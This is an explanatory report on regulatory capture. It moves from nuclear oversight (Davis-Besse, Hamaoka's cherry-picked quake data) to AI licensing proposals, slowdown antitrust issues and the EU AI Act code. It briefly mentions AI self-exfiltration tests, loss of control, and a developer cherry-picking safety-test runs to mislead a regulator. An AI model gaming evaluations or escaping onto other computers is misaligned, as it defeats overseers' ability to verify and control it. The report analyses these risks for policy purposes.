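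### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not belong to a ministry that promotes nuclear power. In 2001 it learned that metal tubes passing through the lids of some reactors were cracking. If a tube broke off, cooling water would escape. In August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect the tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refueling stop at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then compromised and let it run until February 16.

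The inspection found the cracks that the NRC had expected. It also found, unexpectedly, that boric acid in the leaking water had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the lid's six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's pressurized water, and it had begun to bulge. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

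In December 2002, the NRC's own Inspector General reported that the delay happened "in large part" because the agency wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency had set a goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on companies. The Inspector General also thought the NRC had informally begun to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant.

The five-member commission that runs the NRC rejected most of this. Its chairman replied on its behalf (Meserve 2003, in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*) that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern in waiting until February. He argued that the staff had judged the cracks correctly and did not know about the corrosion, so it was unfair to blame them for a danger discovered later. The commission conceded that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner.

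GAO, the audit office, was more critical of the NRC. The NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, so it borrowed guidance meant for license changes and did not always follow it. It took more than a year to explain its decision. Its risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC normally accepted. GAO could not tell whether the decision was reasonable because the NRC had documented so little of it.

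But the delay was probably not the worst mistake. The NRC later estimated that the plant had run for a year with about a 6-in-1,000 chance of damage to the reactor core. If 100 reactors ran at that risk for a year, the chance of core damage in at least one would be about 45%. If the risk was even throughout the year, the 47-day delay added less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of core damage, although the figure may have been higher because the hole was growing.

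The corrosion had been developing for years. In 2000, an NRC inspector at the plant had information about rust and acid deposits on the lid but did not recognize what they meant. The agency inspected the plant less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. NRC managers later acknowledged an "institutional failure" in their oversight that year, according to the Inspector General's follow-up memo (Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*). FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that employees had knowingly misrepresented the reactor's condition.

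Company fees paid for about 87% of the NRC's budget in 2004, but a nuclear plant, like a drug company, cannot choose another federal regulator. The evidence fits cultural capture better than a financial bargain. The agency trusted the company and worried about the company's costs. By 2004 it had ordered only one operating plant to close in 28 years, after control room staff fell asleep on duty. Still, the inspection that exposed the hole happened because the NRC demanded it. The rule was too weak, but it still made the public safer.

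### Did strict licensing keep out safer reactors?

Nearly all American power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. The design came largely from the Navy's submarine program, and regulators wrote many of their detailed rules around it. For example, the rules on emergency cooling assume solid fuel in metal tubes, but some molten-salt designs instead dissolve the fuel in the coolant. A company with such a design has to seek exemptions or show that it can meet a rule's purpose another way, and it pays the NRC by the hour for the review.

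Some newer reactors could prevent an accident like Fukushima's because they can shed their heat after a shutdown through the natural movement of air or coolant, without pumps or outside power. Rules that keep such reactors out while older ones stay in service raise the risk of an accident. Slow licensing also harms people outside the industry when it prolongs the use of coal, because air pollution from coal plants kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting nuclear accidents.

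NuScale spent more than $500 million winning approval for its small reactor design. The design used ordinary water, so a less familiar one might have faced an even harder review. However, approval did not get the reactor built. NuScale's first customers canceled their project in 2023 after its expected costs rose.

The Vogtle plant in Georgia also suggests that construction is a bigger obstacle than licensing. Its owners applied for a license for two new reactors in 2008 and received it in 2012, but the reactors did not enter service until 2023 and 2024. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and their manufacturer went bankrupt during construction. The reactors can cool themselves for three days without power, so the NRC did approve a safer design, although it was still water-cooled.

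The history is mixed as well. US utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, mostly because demand for electricity had slowed and construction had become expensive. US regulators also allowed several reactors that were not cooled by water to operate. One of them, the sodium-cooled Fermi 1 near Detroit, partly melted in 1966. Sodium does not need the high pressure that water does, but it burns in air. A newer design is not always safer, and regulators have less evidence about a design that nobody has run for long.

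Licensing probably slowed unfamiliar designs and made some too expensive to try, but it is much less likely to have been the main reason the United States built so few reactors. There is little evidence that established nuclear companies captured the regulator to keep competitors out, since they have campaigned for easier licensing. A regulator that knows one technology well will ask more questions about another, for much the same reason that the FDA needs less new information from a drug company it knows.

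### Congress and the president push for speed

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. It also cut the hourly fee for companies seeking approval of advanced reactors to less than half the normal rate.

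President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and limited the fees it could collect for each review, so a slow review could cost the agency money. This puts more pressure on reviewers than the FDA's deadlines do, because the FDA does not lose a drug company's fee by finishing late. The order also required the NRC to revise all its rules and reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk. In June Trump fired one of the five commissioners.

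Two large proposals followed in 2026. The first, at 553 pages, may be the most important change to reactor licensing in a generation, according to Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The second, in September, would also change the rules for operating plants (Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Its stated aims include removing outdated requirements and paying more attention to the likelihood and severity of accidents. That could improve safety if it moves inspectors from trivial problems to serious ones, but Davis-Besse shows the danger of relying on such estimates. The NRC's assessment of that plant left out the corrosion because nobody at the agency knew about it.

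In October the NRC finished its first major reactor rule under the order. Companies can now support an application with test results from reactors authorized by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense). *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor* (2026) states that the applicant must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety, such as a different site. Real test data should help a regulator judge an unfamiliar design. But reviewers with 18 months to decide may give too much weight to another department's approval, especially since the Energy Department's job includes promoting nuclear power.

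### Separating promotion from safety

The United States had once tried to remove the same conflict. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. At hearings in 1972, some of its own experts said that their doubts about emergency cooling systems had not been considered fairly. Congress abolished the agency in 1974, gave its safety work to the NRC and moved its development work to a body that later became part of the Energy Department.

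The split did not change the regulator's habits at once. Most of the NRC's first employees came from the old agency. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse and operators mistakenly turned off emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC made sure that operators at other plants learned from this. In March 1979 the same valve failure and the same operator error led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

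This makes the split look necessary but far from sufficient. No one can compare the NRC with an Atomic Energy Commission that was never split, and the NRC did become much stricter after 1979. But while the split removed a duty to promote nuclear power, the NRC still had to decide how much a company's costs should matter. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the 2025 order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear development, which would restore part of the duty to promote without merging any agencies.

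Japan made a similar split after Fukushima. In September 2012 it replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. It kept reactors closed until they met new standards, including stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports 15 restarts since the accident, from a fleet that once had 54 reactors.

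The new regulator, the NRA, has refused the industry things it badly wanted. It barred TEPCO from running its largest plant between 2021 and 2023 because of poor security. In 2024 it rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. But its independence has limits. In 2023 parliament gave the economy ministry more control over how long reactors may run, and one of the NRA's five commissioners voted against the change. NRA officials had discussed it privately with the ministry beforehand.

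### The false earthquake data at Hamaoka

The new system's hardest test came at Hamaoka, a plant on the coast southwest of Tokyo in an area where scientists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. It simulated possible earthquakes to estimate the strongest shaking the reactors might face. It told the NRA that it had generated 20 seismic waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. In fact, employees first picked the wave they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

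This trick is easy with enough simulations to choose from. Suppose the simulations average 1,000 units of shaking, with a standard deviation of 200, and the company wants to report 800. A random sample of 20 would average 800 or less only about once in 260,000 tries, but a company that can search thousands of simulations will easily find 20 that do. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Chubu had a contractor choose from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. A regulator who sees only the chosen 20 cannot detect the problem. An AI developer could similarly mislead a regulator by running a safety test a thousand times and submitting 20 hand-picked results.

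TerraDaily reported that in September 2023 the NRA approved Chubu's estimate of shaking at 1,200 gal, slightly more than the acceleration of gravity. The regulator learned of a problem only in February 2025, from a whistleblower. It questioned the company from May and suspended the review in December. According to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*, the NRA kept the matter from the public during that time partly to protect the whistleblower, whereas the old ministry had given an informant's name to TEPCO.

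Outside lawyers hired by Chubu reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved misconduct. The falsification had begun by 2012, and senior managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. According to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026), top managers had reprimanded the restart team over the slow review, which may have pushed employees toward fraud. The president and the chairman resigned, although investigators did not directly link either to the manipulation.

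A Japanese anti-nuclear group, quoted by WISE International (2026), complained that the NRA had failed to notice the decline of Chubu's safety culture. The criticism is fair, since the agency studied the application for years. But according to the investigators' findings, the company deceived the regulator, which is different from capturing it. The false approval also put nobody in danger, because the reactors had to stay off until the whole review was finished. At Davis-Besse the reactor kept running while the regulator decided what to do, so the regulator's ignorance was much more dangerous. Japan's caution did mean that it burned more imported coal and gas while its reactors stood idle.

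The NRA's staff have put the case in the most serious of four categories, and the authorities expect to penalize Chubu before the end of 2026, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026). Chubu has withdrawn its applications but plans to submit new ones after it reforms its management. Unless the NRA asks for every simulation or runs its own, it will again have to trust the company's choice of waves.

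## The proposal to license AI developers

Running a nuclear power plant in the United States requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham brought up that rule and asked whether powerful AI tools should also need a license. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answered that his company had been calling for this. Stigler's theory suggests that a leading company may want licenses in order to keep out competitors. Some critics go further and argue that regulating AI this heavily could raise the risk of human extinction.

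### What Altman asked for

Altman's plan had three parts, according to the hearing record in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would also audit the model, so that the public did not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

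He wanted lighter rules for startups, individual researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. He said the easiest dividing line would be the amount of computing power that went into a model. He preferred a line based on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent, though he admitted this was harder.

IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. If those rules are weak, they could do more harm than a new agency would, even though they sound more modest. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule that covered only the companies adapting an AI system led the system's original developer to spend less on safety.

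Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new system. Altman said he loved his current job, but offered to recommend other people. An agency that hired on OpenAI's advice could easily come to share OpenAI's assumptions, which is how cultural capture starts. But few people outside the leading developers had experience testing such models in 2023.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made a more detailed case. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. It proposed that government help set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licenses. Several of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper listed regulatory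 capture and centralization among the risks of such a system.

### Who can afford a license

Suppose a license costs every developer $20 million a year in staff, testing and audits. For a large developer with $10 billion in sales and a 20% profit margin, profit would fall from $2 billion to $1.98 billion. A startup with $50 million in sales and the same margin would go from a $10 million profit to a $10 million loss. Each time such a startup closed and its customers moved to the large developer, the large developer would gain about $10 million in profit, so after three closures it would earn more than it did before the rule. A slow review would hurt the startup more, because a company with one product may earn nothing while it waits.

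None of this requires lobbying or a biased regulator. An exemption for small developers can solve much of the problem, and recent US laws and bills use size thresholds for that purpose. But the right threshold is hard to maintain. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover much smaller firms. He expected the cost of a given capability to fall about tenfold within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in two years, and a small company could build it.

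If the law requires a license for any model above a fixed level of capability, small companies could eventually reach that level and bear costs meant for the largest developers. If the threshold rises with the frontier instead, a small company could build a dangerous model without a license. Ball would regulate the leading companies as a whole instead of individual models, which would spare small companies those costs but do nothing to make their models safer.

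In the example, a license costs 2% of a $1 billion training run, so companies at the frontier would hardly notice it. It would mainly be a barrier for companies slightly behind them.

### Do AI companies want a barrier?

The AI companies' record since 2023 does not clearly show whether they wanted regulation as a barrier to smaller competitors. In May 2025 Altman told senators that the country only had to keep doing what had worked, in testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his earlier appearance. Either OpenAI did not badly need a barrier or it saw no chance of getting one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of its rival Anthropic, supported a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Because that requirement applies only to the largest developers, it is a poor way to keep out small ones.

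By July 2026, however, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all published proposals for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. The R Street Institute reports that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Companies under that much pressure have good reason to want protection, but this does not show that they sought it, as Carpenter and Moss's standard would require an accuser to do.

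David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, compared Amodei's plans to the DMV, the office that issues driver's licenses. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge of capture, since established truckers also thrived under the rules Stigler described.

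### Four stories about extinction

The 2023 essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues through four short stories. Its author did not expect all of them to come true, and some exclude each other. But the author strongly expected to see more than one of these patterns if heavy regulation passed. Only two of the stories involve anything like capture.

| Story | What happens | What does the harm |
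|---|---|---|
| Misdirected effort | A safety engineer must fix a model's trouble with recognizing faces, because the agency demands it, and has to stop investigating a more worrying ability | Outdated rules |
| Familiar applicants | The agency lets large AI labs and military contractors use powerful computers, but refuses a small group that wants to study how models work | Rules written around large organizations, possibly through capture |
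| Shutdown at home | The United States closes its AI companies, and research moves to countries that care less about safety | Heavy rules, without capture |
| Licensed giants | A license requirement ends useful open-source models, and three companies take over most of the economy | Entry-barrier capture |

The story about misdirected effort may show only that the rule failed to help, not that it made anything worse. The engineer has already investigated the worrying ability for two months, with a colleague's help for one of them, and they have found nothing. The manager's boss is impatient to release the model, so without the agency, the company might have released it sooner. A real agency could still do harm if it used up the time of people who would otherwise have found a serious flaw.

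The agency could prefer familiar applicants without being corrupt, and Carpenter's explanation of why the FDA decides faster on established companies' drugs would apply here too. In the shutdown story, the American industry loses everything, which is close to the opposite of capture. That story is an argument against a country acting alone, and it does not apply to a license that most companies could get.

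The story about licensed giants shows most clearly how capture could lead to catastrophe. Once open-source models disappear, customers have to buy from the licensed companies, whose profits double. This rewards the companies pushing hardest to build more powerful systems. The story assumes that the license does little to make those companies careful. If it made them careful, the extra profit would matter much less.

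### Can governments do better than companies?

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) argues, mostly without relying on capture, that governments have little reason to prevent human extinction because nearly all the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after any politician's term. They have strong reasons to compete militarily and to please well-organized groups. For example, governments held back civilian nuclear power while racing to build nuclear weapons.

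Tabarrok also doubts that safety advocates can control what happens to their ideas. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Environmentalists similarly lost control of the US environmental laws they fought for in the 1970s. One of the most important now delays solar and wind farms while granting exemptions to oil and gas.

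One reader objected that companies are at least as shortsighted as governments. Tabarrok replied that the price of a business reflects its future profits, so even a farmer about to retire has a reason to look after the soil. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however many people a disaster kills, so its price leaves out most of the harm from a catastrophe. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly flawed and asks for a reason to think governments would improve them.

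Surveys find that 62–79% of people support regulating AI, but Thomas Metcalf warns in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that safety rules in this field have enormous potential for capture, and that how officials design them matters as much as their goals. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Capture in this sense doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe more likely, because a license that let a few companies overcharge everyone could still keep a dangerous model off the market.

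*Both eyes open* (2023) comes closer to linking the two. It suggests that companies might find ways to reward regulators for approving their systems, and that such regulation could be worse than none because it could act as a smokescreen and discourage leaders from taking drastic action when they most need to. The false assurance would then mislead the government itself, much as Japan's nuclear regulator came to believe that a severe accident could not happen. The paper does not estimate how likely this is, because its mathematical model does not include capture.

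### The case for regulating anyway

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of AI regulation already knew how often regulation fails. He said they wanted it because they thought unregulated development of human-level AI was even more likely to end in disaster. He compared regulating AI to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, disagreed. Ngo thought that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people might cause a catastrophe, by enabling a totalitarian government or by handing AI to officials who were worse than companies at making it safe. A simple calculation shows why the two could not easily agree on whether to try regulation, even if they agreed on how often it fails. Suppose a rule has an even chance of halving the risk or adding 10 percentage points to it. Someone who thinks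 the risk is 80% should expect the rule to lower it to 65%. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% should expect the rule to raise it to 12.5%.

Kokotajlo took capture seriously and recalled having called it the most likely outcome. Kokotajlo particularly feared a pause that exempted the large companies that most needed to stop, and therefore preferred rules that would be hard to bend, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their most capable internal systems can do. This is a better answer than the comparison with surgery, because a rule that is hard to bend is less likely to go wrong.

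Aircraft rules, for comparison, probably waste some engineers' time and favor large manufacturers, yet they almost certainly make flying safer. But aviation regulators can learn from accidents, and experts largely agree about what makes an aircraft safe. AI researchers disagree even about which systems are dangerous, so a law could lock in a mistaken theory for years. That risk is greatest for laws that require a particular method. Requiring companies to disclose their test results could instead help settle the disagreement.

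Even weak rules that stop no model by themselves might reduce the risk, because safety tests, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers could reveal alarming behavior early enough for governments to respond. But they might also satisfy the public and make stronger rules harder to pass. The evidence on whether small steps lead to larger ones is mixed. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) treats capture as one reason to consider making rules before harm occurs. This makes sense if companies gain influence as they grow, since a legislature that waits will face stronger lobbying.

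### Competition, races and open models

A business will probably drop an AI model that leaks its data or deletes its files. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help strangers make a weapon, because other people would suffer most of the harm. Competition therefore rewards some kinds of safety but does little to encourage the kind that matters most for preventing a catastrophe.

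Competition can also push companies to take risks. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why this pressure is hard to escape. All the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. The signers are good witnesses to this pressure because they face it themselves, although their employers could also gain from a rule that held back rivals.

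If racing is the main danger, having fewer developers might help. Suppose each company in a slowdown has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others. The chance that they all keep it is 73% with three companies but only 35% with ten. In the story about licensed giants, one character sarcastically praises this advantage, and another replies that coordination is always easier if only a few people have power. The sarcasm is fair, because a license that left three developers would also make it easier for them to lobby together, as Stigler's theory predicts.

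Open-weight models are the hardest case. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run, study and change the model. Outside researchers can look for flaws without the developer's permission. But the developer often cannot monitor how people use the model, and people can frequently remove its safeguards with very little computing power, as Ball explains. In 2025 he thought the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change with the next generation.

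A license that required developers to monitor every user would in effect ban open weights, even if the law never mentioned them. The ban could be broader than necessary even if the danger were real, as with AT&T's claim of "harm to the network". A narrower law might allow open release of any model that passed tests for specific dangers. Lawmakers could also require closed developers to give outside researchers access, but somebody would have to choose the researchers, and the company would want to influence the choice. Nobody has measured whether open models prevent more harm through outside research than they cause through misuse, so the effect of this entry barrier on catastrophic risk is unclear.

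### The dispute over a coordinated slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI companies should be able to pause together. Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, wanted to give society and safety research time to catch up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They worried that AI might soon design its own successors. Anthropic expected to slow down if other leading developers did so too and could prove it. Without that proof, the least cautious companies might use the pause to catch up with the others.

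The same month, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development. He wrote that governments' early steps were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

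On September 12 Amodei published another essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, publicly agreed the same day. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold certain safety conversations without requiring officials to take part. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law, as reported in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

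Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements controlled its safety. The four executives' public statements are fairly weak evidence of a binding agreement, because none of the executives committed to a date or a limit.

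A firm agreement would carry much greater legal risk. US courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reason, including agreements to limit output, and they could see a pause as an agreement of that kind. Courts may also not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

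In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) shows how the risk depends on the design. His main example is a plan in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a danger test, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone fixes the problem.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Practical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
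| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Lower than for a joint agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back the others | Everyone has to trust the auditor |
| The companies sign a joint agreement with inspections and penalties | High, because the terms that make it work also prove that it exists | Each company gains by cheating |
| Congress requires companies to stop at set danger levels | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress seems unlikely to pass one soon |

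Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because it could become cover for ordinary collusion. He would prefer the government to explain which kinds of safety cooperation it considers legal. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, had already opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. In the earlier *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026), he argued that policymakers already had the tools to fix the problem. But guidance would not fully protect the companies, because customers and state governments could still sue.

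A private agreement to slow down is not regulatory capture, because it involves no public policy. A waiver would be a policy, and whether it served the public would depend on what it allowed. Letting companies share a test for biological weapons would benefit the public and hardly reduce competition, while letting them agree on release dates could protect their lead as well as the public. Companies in such an agreement would also worry that those outside it would keep working and catch up, which would give them a reason to ask for a law that bound everyone. That law could turn the slowdown into an entry barrier if it made newcomers wait while the leaders kept selling their existing models.

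Fortune reports that President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Without a waiver or a new law, the safest legal course is for each company to slow down on its own. Anthropic thinks this would mainly change who is in the lead.

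## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union already regulates the most capable AI models, while American officials are still arguing over whether to do so. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the part that covers these models. Companies lobbied on the law for years and then commented on drafts of a code of practice that explains how to obey it. Both texts are now finished and can be compared with what the industry wanted.

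### What the Act requires

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can add other models, for example after an alert from its panel of outside scientists, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

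The Act leaves it to the code to specify which risks to assess and how thoroughly. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that stays out must show this in some other way and may face closer scrutiny (Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025)).

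The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, each developer should write a safety framework that sets, before release, how much risk the developer will accept. An AI developer therefore proposes both the limit on its risk and the measurement of it, whereas Germany's banks only estimated their own risk. The Commission's AI Office can object to both the limit and the measurement.

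### Who should carry the duties

The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and barely addressed general-purpose models. Lawmakers then considered treating the models themselves as high-risk. OpenAI argued against this in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, which Time magazine published in June 2023. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. On that view, most of the duties would fall on the customers.

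In May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within two days. He could sincerely have wanted licenses for future models and lighter rules for current ones, but the contrast is a good reason to judge a company by its comments on draft laws.

OpenAI's objection had some merit. The same model can write poems and screen job applicants, and the full high-risk paperwork makes little sense for writing poems. In June 2023 the European Parliament settled on a shorter list of requirements for these models, and OpenAI said it supported putting them in a separate category.

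The most serious attempt to remove those duties came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for general-purpose models through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, had argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder.

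The three governments' plan would have put binding duties only on companies that adapt or use a model. Laufer and colleagues found that this arrangement can backfire. The plan failed, and the deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding duties for the most powerful models. The Act also allows penalties. Mistral still benefited, because open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from much of the paperwork.

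The governments also wanted a European company that could compete with American companies, so France might have taken the same position even if Cédric O had never joined Mistral. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, which embarrassed politicians who had defended it as an independent European alternative.

### How the code changed between drafts

The experts published drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on July 10, 2025 (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025)). The list of risks that a developer must assess changed considerably.

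| Risk | First draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Required | Required |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Required | Required |
| Loss of control over a model | Listed | Required | Required |
| Large-scale manipulation | Listed | Required | Required |
| Models that automate AI research | Listed | A capability to consider, not a risk of its own | Same as third draft |
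| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Optional | Covered by a general duty to look for risks to fundamental rights |

Birhane and colleagues write that the code was "diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". This fairly describes the third draft, which drew protests from members of parliament who had negotiated the Act. The final text partly reversed the change. A developer must now look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but has more freedom to decide that none is serious enough to count.

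The dangers most likely to kill many people stayed on the required list throughout, except for automated AI research, which could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to test the results. Dario Amodei included it among the four dangers he wanted governments to test for in 2026. The code requires developers to consider it as a possible source of other risks, but not to assess it separately.

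The final code makes outside evaluation mandatory, although the drafters had discussed removing it (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. The comparison depends partly on scores in standard tests.

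The second exemption saves effort when a company releases a minor variation of a tested model. It also lets a flaw that the first evaluator missed pass into later models without another outsider looking for it. Suppose five similar models share a dangerous flaw, and any one outside evaluation has a 60% chance of finding it. If five evaluators examine one model each and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is about 1%. If an outsider evaluates only the first model, the chance of missing it is 40%.

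### Who signed

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers did not sign either. All of these companies must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

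Meta refused to sign the code, so it is hard to argue that the code simply gave large companies what they wanted. But signing took fairly little extra work for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, because each had already published a safety framework of the kind the code requires. If those frameworks are inadequate, the code could help entrench them.

The code is a weak entry barrier because few small companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations. More will be able to as computing gets cheaper, a problem Ball warned about with any fixed threshold. The maximum fine could hurt a small company more. It is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €50 million in sales could therefore be fined 30% of a year's revenue, though fines must be proportionate and a regulator would be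 unlikely to demand that much.

For a large company, the maximum fine of 3% of annual sales is about 11 days' revenue. If the company thought it had a one-in-four chance of paying that, the expected cost would be less than three days' revenue, and it might prefer that to a long delay for more testing. The Commission's power to restrict a model or take it off the European market should worry it more.

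### The simplification package

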